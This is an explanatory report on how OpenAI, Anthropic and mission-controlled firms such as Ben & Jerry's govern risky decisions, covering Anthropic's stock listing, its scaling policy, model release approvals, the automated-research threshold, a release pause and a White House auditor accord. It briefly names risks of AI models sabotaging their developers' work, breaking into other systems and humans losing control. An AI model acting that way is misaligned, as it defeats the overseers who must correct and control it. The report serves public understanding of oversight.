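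This gives the trustees a good reason to build up their knowledge and staff long before then. A Trust that has spent years approving whatever the founders wanted would be poorly prepared to oversee a new chief executive, especially one ordinary investors had pushed the board to hire.

### Protection from investors and the founders' gain in power

Anthropic justifies the new structure in its filing, quoted by KSL, by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An investment fund that dislikes a costly delay can sell its shares or complain, but it cannot vote out the directors responsible. A competitor also cannot take control by buying shares. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for the company in 2022 that its directors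 would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to own it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer, and at Anthropic the founders could also vote against it.

The listing has made it easier for stockholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance its interests. Under the 2 percent rule for private companies, a stockholder would have needed roughly $28 billion in shares at the offer price to bring such a case. Now $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares, is enough. Investors could sue because they think the board is reckless or too cautious, but they would probably lose under Delaware's lenient test.

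Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale after costs, and Mowshowitz says it already had $131 billion. With that much money, it can afford to lose $1 billion by holding back a model for three months.

Investors' votes are only one source of commercial pressure. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing. That is more than 13 years of sales at the rate the company earned revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very quickly. Its suppliers have influence without votes, because their contracts set out when they must provide financing and what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. There is no public evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press for a model release.

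The case against the structure is that the founders manage the company as well as guard its mission. They set the growth plans, signed the computing contracts and each own stock worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Their pledge to give most of it away weakens the financial motive, but people who have spent years building a company usually have other reasons to want it to win. Before the listing, the founders could block changes to the Trust but could not outvote other stockholders on their own. Now they can win any general vote, choose three directors and overrule the trustees if employees agree.

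Frazier calls the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen". He describes the choice of five trustees as a gamble on their character, and notes that the founders helped choose the first ones. Relying on the founders could also be called a gamble on character, though nobody outside the founders' own group can replace them.

Each argument is right about a different danger. If the main threat to safety is shareholders who want quick profits, the founders' votes are a stronger defence than the Trust alone, because 50.1 percent of the votes is much harder to erode than the goodwill of a few trustees. But those votes make things worse if the main threat is that Anthropic's own leaders misjudge a model. OpenAI's experience suggests that the second danger deserves at least as much attention, because its directors lost to a chief executive with loyal staff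 and a rich partner even though its investors had no votes.

The trustees still have one strong way to counter the founders. The current structure allows them to fill all four of their seats with people willing to vote against management.

### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

On the cover of its filing, Anthropic described its duty to balance stockholders' interests against other interests. Buyers therefore knew that the directors might give up some profit, but not how much or in what circumstances. This message was milder than OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI advised investors to think of their money almost as a donation.

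Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his account, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem. It wanted the whole industry to slow the most advanced research together and would not do so alone. It also told investors that it would lose to its competitors unless it used AI to speed up its AI research, a process that Christiano fears could end in people losing control.

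Lawyers write stock market filings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a cautious tone is not good evidence of what its leaders believe. Dario Amodei said at the Nasdaq on the first day of trading that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. But investors can hold the company to what is in the filing. A blunter warning there would have made it easier, if Anthropic later gives up a lot of revenue for safety, to tell stockholders that they knew what they were buying.

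Experts whom Ortutay interviewed say the company also has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that the mission "needs machinery". An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's test results could supply some of that machinery by giving stockholders and the public something to compare with the board's account.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Sharma suggests that investors watch whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for just over two weeks and had not yet had to report quarterly results hurt by a delayed model.

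## How Anthropic decides whether to release a model

Two members of Anthropic's management decide whether to release a model. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's main safety policy. The directors, whom Anthropic's trustees and founders choose, do not normally vote on releases. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the two managers make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

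Anthropic's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, as any board can. But nobody has to ask the directors before a release, so they would normally have to intervene on their own initiative. OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate also makes the final decision on a release, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has an explicit right to halt it.

### The steps around a release

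The policy centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers the most severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. For each danger, Anthropic sets out what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

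| Step | Who acts | Force under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Write the report | Anthropic's own experts | Required |
| Comment on the draft | Staff, and usually outside experts | Anthropic must ask staff for comments but need not follow them |
| Approve the report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required; this is the actual decision |
| Receive the decision, the report and the staff comments | Board and Trust | Anthropic must send them, but only after the decision |
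| Review the report from outside | Reviewers whom the Trust has approved | Required in some cases; the findings are advisory |
| Approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Board and Trust | Required; either can refuse |

The last row describes the only case in which anyone outside management must agree. It applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but argues that its models add little to the risk competitors have already created. If this argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which gives the trustees a direct veto; otherwise they act through the directors they elect.

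A veto makes sense here, because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that its competitors are doing the same thing. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could decide that the comparison played only a minor role. The board could also abolish the veto by changing the policy, since the Trust can't veto changes.

Risk Reports also follow a separate timetable from releases. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at the same time. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis. According to Kahn, the trustees receive reports on a model before its release, but the policy guarantees them only regular briefings.

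The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of breaches. Requiring a second person's approval gives some protection against a hasty decision by the chief executive. However, the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer, or on what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If Amodei can replace an officer who refuses to approve a release, the refusal gives little protection unless the board supports it. Anthropic could easily strengthen the post by requiring the Trust's consent to dismiss the officer.

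Anthropic must arrange an outside review of any Risk Report if the Trust asks for one. Even if the Trust doesn't ask, Anthropic must arrange a review when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and can publish their criticism, but not the company's secrets.

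Outside reviewers' criticism may come too late to affect the decision. The board and the Trust usually see the report only after the two managers have approved it. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

### The end of the promise to pause alone

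Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, the company still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause, whatever its competitors did.

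On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with Version 3.0. The new policy separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what others do, from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. In the current version, Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In two cases, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. It has not promised to wait if a competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards, when commercial pressure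 to release would probably be greatest.

Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

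The old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI objects that the new policy still relies on Anthropic to report on itself, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But it considers an honest policy better than commitments Anthropic would not keep.

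Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause, during which it could lose customers and researchers to less careful companies. It is weaker for a three-month delay to finish a particular safeguard, which a company with Anthropic's cash can survive. The old rule also made it easier for cautious officers to oppose a release, because they could point to a missing safeguard and say that the policy forbade releasing the model. Now they have to persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefits.

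Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, so the February rewrite probably needed the same approval. The trustees could have argued against it but not blocked it. It is slightly odd that the board must approve changes to the release rules but not, in most cases, the releases themselves.

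Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The most important change for oversight came on 29 April, when the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers, and made regular briefings a formal requirement (Anthropic, 2026). These changes do more to keep the trustees informed than to help them block decisions.

### Breach reports and a resignation

Employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to take it to a director. Anthropic must investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether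 to tell the public.

Staff also need to know enough to notice a breach. Anthropic must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a version with few redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Until July, the policy required Anthropic to show the complete report to everyone with that clearance. The company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, it must also hire an outsider to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

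Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on social media in early September 2026, after three years of working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

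Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that employees' worry increased with seniority. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

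Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The company had recently described steps it was taking to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict. Later that month its chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had come to this view over the previous few months, so the resignation was at most one influence.

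The internal reporting process would not have helped Coxon much. His published complaint was that Anthropic was racing, and since February the policy had allowed it to keep going when competitors did. An employee who thinks the rules are too weak can comment on a draft Risk Report, but has no breach to report. Hubinger's and Marks's posts are better evidence of Anthropic's openness, since both criticised the company's prospects in public while working there. Neither said that Anthropic had released a particular model against their advice.

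### Automated research and the release of Mythos 5.2

Some revealing safety judgments in 2026 concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold for this capability met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

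Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement would be 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic found the threshold hard to apply even before the rewrite. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

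In July Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold again. Progress that is steady or slowing no longer counts, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself, which steady progress may not indicate. Still, it made the change just as its models came close to the threshold.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible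 that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Good outside access let METR make that calculation, which a reader of the public report could not have done. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's text, though METR could disclose whether it had done so. Some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models also stayed secret. METR published its review on 5 November, more than two months after the Risk Report.

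Four days later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, as it began presenting its shares to investors, it told the stock market regulator that it had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Basing the decision on a forecast is also sensible. Anthropic said in the same filing that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards, so waiting for proof would probably mean acting too late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate public announcement.

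Meeting the threshold called for Anthropic to do more security research, keep records of all critical AI development work, study Claude's behavior more closely, and produce Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic did not have to withdraw Mythos 5.2 or delay the next model. Its promises to delay also depend on competitors, and OpenAI had a model of similar ability.

It is unclear whether the strictest rules had even started to apply. The policy ties the automatic outside review and the promises to delay to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming such a model, so it could argue that those rules would apply only to a later one. However, the promise to delay when it is ahead also covers models it will "imminently develop".

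Under the policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the release of Mythos 5.2 without asking the board or the Trust. They had to make an uncertain judgment the day before Anthropic began pitching itself to investors. This doesn't make the judgment wrong, but a second opinion from someone with no stake in the timing would have been especially valuable.

### The pause of 30 November

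Three weeks after releasing the two models, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei had announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training.

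Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. He considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

The pause is the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes act alone even though it no longer promises to. It went further than Mowshowitz had expected after reading the stock market filing in October. In April, Anthropic had added to the policy that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

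It is harder to judge how much the pause cost Anthropic. The company had just released its strongest models and could go on selling them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news. Anthropic was also under growing criticism from AI safety researchers. The day before it listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have now signed the statement, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei may have acted out of conviction, but caution was also good for the company's reputation at the time.

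Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can also end the pause without a vote by the directors or the trustees. They would need approval from both only if they justified the next release largely by pointing to the risks competitors were already creating.

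## Mission-controlled companies outside AI: Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

The mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic are relatively new, and there are few publicly known occasions when they opposed managers or investors. Some older companies outside AI have a longer record. From 2000, the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who could overrule its owner on some questions. The directors and the owner ended up in court, and by early 2026 all of those directors had gone. A school trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have had milder conflicts.

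### The deal of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They paid good wages, bought from sustainable sources and campaigned against a growth hormone for dairy cows. By 1999 the company's shares had lost almost half their peak value, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the whole company in 2000 and, to get the deal, accepted a board it would not control. Fried and Reiter, who describe the arrangement in detail, know of no earlier company that let guardians like this board override investors. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper, but they do not identify which one.

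The Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever appointed two directors, one of whom was the chief executive. The other nine elected their own successors and the chair, and none of the nine could be removed unless a majority of them requested it.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances, operations and anything else the agreement did not give to the board. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and it allocated the company's charitable giving. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

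The independent directors therefore had a veto in some areas but no staff to carry out their decisions. Every employee, including those who ran the company's website, answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen.

For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. Ben & Jerry's released flavours in support of Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and they say Unilever gave way. They more than once considered suing Unilever but did not.

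Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, judged the independent board "surprisingly resilient" at protecting the mission, and much more effective than promises in a contract. That was a fair reading of the first twenty years, but the board lost all its independent members within a year of the article.

### The 2021 decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, and his customers included people in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's could stop selling in the settlements only by leaving Israel.

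On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022, because selling ice cream in the occupied territories was "inconsistent with our values". The chief executive added a sentence, against the board's wishes, saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect their position.

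Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The agreement listed social priorities such as sustainability and philanthropy, and the company's charter called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same passage also committed the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the directors had explicit power over licences. Both sides could find support in the documents, and they settled their first lawsuit before a court ruled.

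In response to the announcement, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and the later exit of its chief executive, Alan Jope. Both events had other likely causes. Unilever had just published disappointing results, and a press report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Another links Jope's departure to a debacle involving the drug company GSK and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, so the ice cream dispute may have contributed, but nobody can say how much of the $10 billion fall it caused.

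In June 2022, Unilever ended the boycott before it took effect. It settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's Hebrew name. He no longer needed a licence that the directors could refuse to renew.

The board sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, but it could refuse a group on reasonable grounds. It later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. When Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again over the payments and over statements on Gaza that it said Unilever had blocked. The board later added a complaint that Unilever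 had censored criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

### How the owner replaced the guardians

In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

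On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He ruled that the 2000 agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The court found that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new rules on who may serve on the board, and the claims over missed payments continue.

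Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

The two sides have also attacked each other in public. In June, Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the brand, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), and Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice". In September, Magnum described Mittal's conduct as chair as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

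Fried and Reiter classify the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" because the owner could not vote them out. They wrote before the August ruling and noted that the directors were contesting the new bylaws. If those bylaws survive, the directors were less insulated than this classification suggests, because the owner could change who was eligible to serve.

DeepMind's founders would have faced a similar problem if Google had turned against the ethics board it promised them in 2014. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected because it can veto changes that harm its special shares, and because two attorneys general can go to court.

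### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk have milder conflicts

The Milton Hershey School Trust holds about 80 percent of the votes in The Hershey Company and can choose every director. Its trustees appoint their own successors, as OpenAI's Foundation directors do. But the trust exists to support a school, which it funds with income from chocolate. According to Fried and Reiter, trustees who let Hershey's directors sacrifice profit for other causes would breach their duty to the pupils.

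The interests of trustees and investors still differ at times. Fried and Reiter cite research by Klick and Sitkoff showing that the trust's control has had costs for Hershey, because directors may defer to what the trustees want. Both sides want the business to make money, but they disagree about how to manage it.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the drug company's directors. Its first aim is to give Novo Nordisk a stable basis for its commercial and research work, which it does mainly by keeping control, since this deters takeovers. It also funds medical research, hospital work on diabetes in Denmark, and humanitarian causes, all of which need a steady flow of money from the company.

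A profitable year gives the guardians of Hershey and Novo Nordisk more to spend on their mission, whereas a safety committee at an AI company may have to block a profitable sale to do its job. The two companies therefore show that guardians can control a large listed company for a long time, but they provide little evidence about whether guardians can make investors accept a loss.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors have more money to give away if the company grows. Fried and Reiter expect this to make them slightly less willing to sacrifice profit.

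### The theory that guardians do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from an idea of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. If a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it dirtier and more profitable, a small shareholder may dislike the plan but will sell anyway, knowing that their shares alone won't decide the outcome. Directors who expect this adopt the dirtier strategy themselves to keep control.

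OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power, but according to the chapter, the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers they paid in shares. Start-ups pay in shares because they are short of cash and because researchers are scarce enough to demand high pay.

Being paid in shares gives employees a reason to favour risky strategies. Someone on a fixed salary usually prefers a stable company, because a risky strategy could end their job and would bring them little extra pay if it succeeded. An employee with shares gains directly if the strategy succeeds, and a skilled AI researcher can quickly find work elsewhere if it fails.

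OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares in between, a stake worth $1 million at the first price would have been worth about $2.8 million at the second. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, between those two sales, some outside investors considered valuing the shares at zero.

Suppliers who own shares can gain in the same way. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can sell their shares if they dislike a board's caution, suppliers can stop the company's work. Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

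One remedy in the chapter is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. A board that has already drifted from its mission would be a poor judge of safety, so the chapter suggests using an outside body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Timing is a harder problem because these awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers could take much longer to appear.

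Another remedy is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay staff in cash. Investors might buy bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Few investors would lend AI companies as much as they need on such terms. The chapter concludes that if the public believes AI is seriously dangerous, it should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

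### The theory that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter are more worried about guardians who resist commercial pressure. A company can reward a manager for higher profits, but nobody knows how to reward a guardian for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure the benefit. Fried and Reiter call guardians whom investors also cannot dismiss "agents without principals", meaning representatives who answer to nobody. Such guardians may pursue a personal cause or misjudge their own power.

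They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the chance that a company's mission guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where directors who wanted to end ice cream sales in Israel helped to make those sales permanent. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, propose to deter unreasonable decisions with a stockholder override like the one Anthropic had at the time. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to include such an override.

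They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI would do less good, and key engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. But they expect the risk to grow over decades. Nobody in 2000 could have guessed that the quiet directors at Ben & Jerry's would have successors who fought Unilever over Israel.

### What three companies can show

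Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They left out Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla, which have mission owners but no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose missions depend on profit. This selection is sensible for studying severe conflicts, but it means that two failures make up most of the evidence, and one more case could change the conclusions.

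Defenders of steward ownership, in which people or foundations bound to a company's purpose control it, can point to other companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research finding that foundation-owned companies are fairly profitable and seem to benefit society. They do better when the foundation keeps some distance from managers and its directors see themselves as owners. Neither condition clearly holds in AI. Most of OpenAI's Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, and the chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will feel like owners while they serve one-year terms. Companies such as Bosch can also fund their own growth, whereas AI laboratories have needed enormous outside funding.

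The evidence that the override helps is even weaker, because no one is known to have used it. Fried and Reiter suggest several reasons why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, including its youth and the people in charge, but admit that "we don't know why". They are still confident that the override helps. Anthropic's three years without a public crisis are weak evidence for this, because Ben & Jerry's went two decades without one and had no override.

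The Ben & Jerry's case also fits their theory less well than it seems. The directors did a great deal, but their boycott failed because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. They might have succeeded with a veto over major asset sales, like the one OpenAI's Foundation has, though probably with even more harm to Unilever. Investors were harmed because the directors did too much, but the mission suffered largely because the directors had too little power for what they attempted. An override would reduce the harm to investors but would not help guardians who have a good reason to say no.

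### An ice cream boycott and a dangerous model

A safety veto is in most ways easier to defend than the boycott was. Israel was at best marginal to Ben & Jerry's stated mission, and the directors could not show that leaving would improve anything they could measure. The safety of a new model is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions, and testers can report how often its safeguards fail, which gives guardians and investors some shared facts to argue about.

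A delay also costs less than a permanent withdrawal, and it may benefit investors. A company that waits three months to fix a fault loses some revenue but may avoid lawsuits and a ban. Unilever's investors could not expect a comparable gain from the boycott.

The harm from too much caution also has to be weighed against the harm from too little. People in the West Bank kept buying ice cream after the Ben & Jerry's board acted, and they would have done so if it hadn't. But if a safety committee fails to act on a model that helps people make biological weapons, many could die. A society that takes this danger seriously should accept some unnecessary delays, even though they would cost investors money.

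AI safety committees can still learn from the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who announced a decision that they had no staff to carry out and that their opponent could legally get around. A committee that orders a delay without knowing whether engineers will obey, or whether a partner can release the same model, could make the same mistake. Broad mandates are also risky, because investors have less to fear from a committee that can delay a model over a specific safety concern than from a board with general authority over a company's values.

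### OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence

OpenAI's crisis was a clear case of Ben & Jerry's risk only if its directors acted as guardians of the mission. The testimony suggests that they dismissed Altman mainly because they no longer trusted him, and any board may dismiss a chief executive for that. Fried and Reiter reply that the motive did not change the result, and they doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right that such directors would have consulted Microsoft first. But a badly prepared dismissal is weak evidence that guardians demand too much safety. OpenAI's investors also suffered no lasting loss, since the employee share sale went ahead at a high price.

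The same episode supports the theory that guardians do too little, because employees and a supplier with a financial stake prevailed over the directors. Guardians who remember this may avoid the next confrontation. The public record since then contains no clear case of guardians at OpenAI or Anthropic blocking something managers were determined to do.

Anthropic's stock market listing weakens Fried and Reiter's account of the company. They expected a listing to dilute the founders' shares, leaving the founders less able to protect the trustees from other investors. Instead, the founders gained a majority of the general vote, so public investors have less of the protection that Fried and Reiter thought would keep guardians reasonable.

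Employees with shares can now help the founders overrule Anthropic's trustees, so the trustees have more to fear from the people *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about. The new structure therefore makes the trustees more likely to do too little than too much, unless staff turn out to care more about safety than about the value of their shares.

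## Internal safety teams, auditors and the rules that require them

Directors, trustees and safety committees depend on the people who test models, the people who check the tests, and any outsiders the company lets in. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House they would strengthen this part of their oversight. Laws in California and the European Union already require some similar measures.

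### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft did not sign, although it can sell products based on OpenAI's technology.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, looking especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems. An internal team must make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls. An independent board committee must receive reports from the auditors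 and from the staff who run the controls.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is supposed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on directors is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

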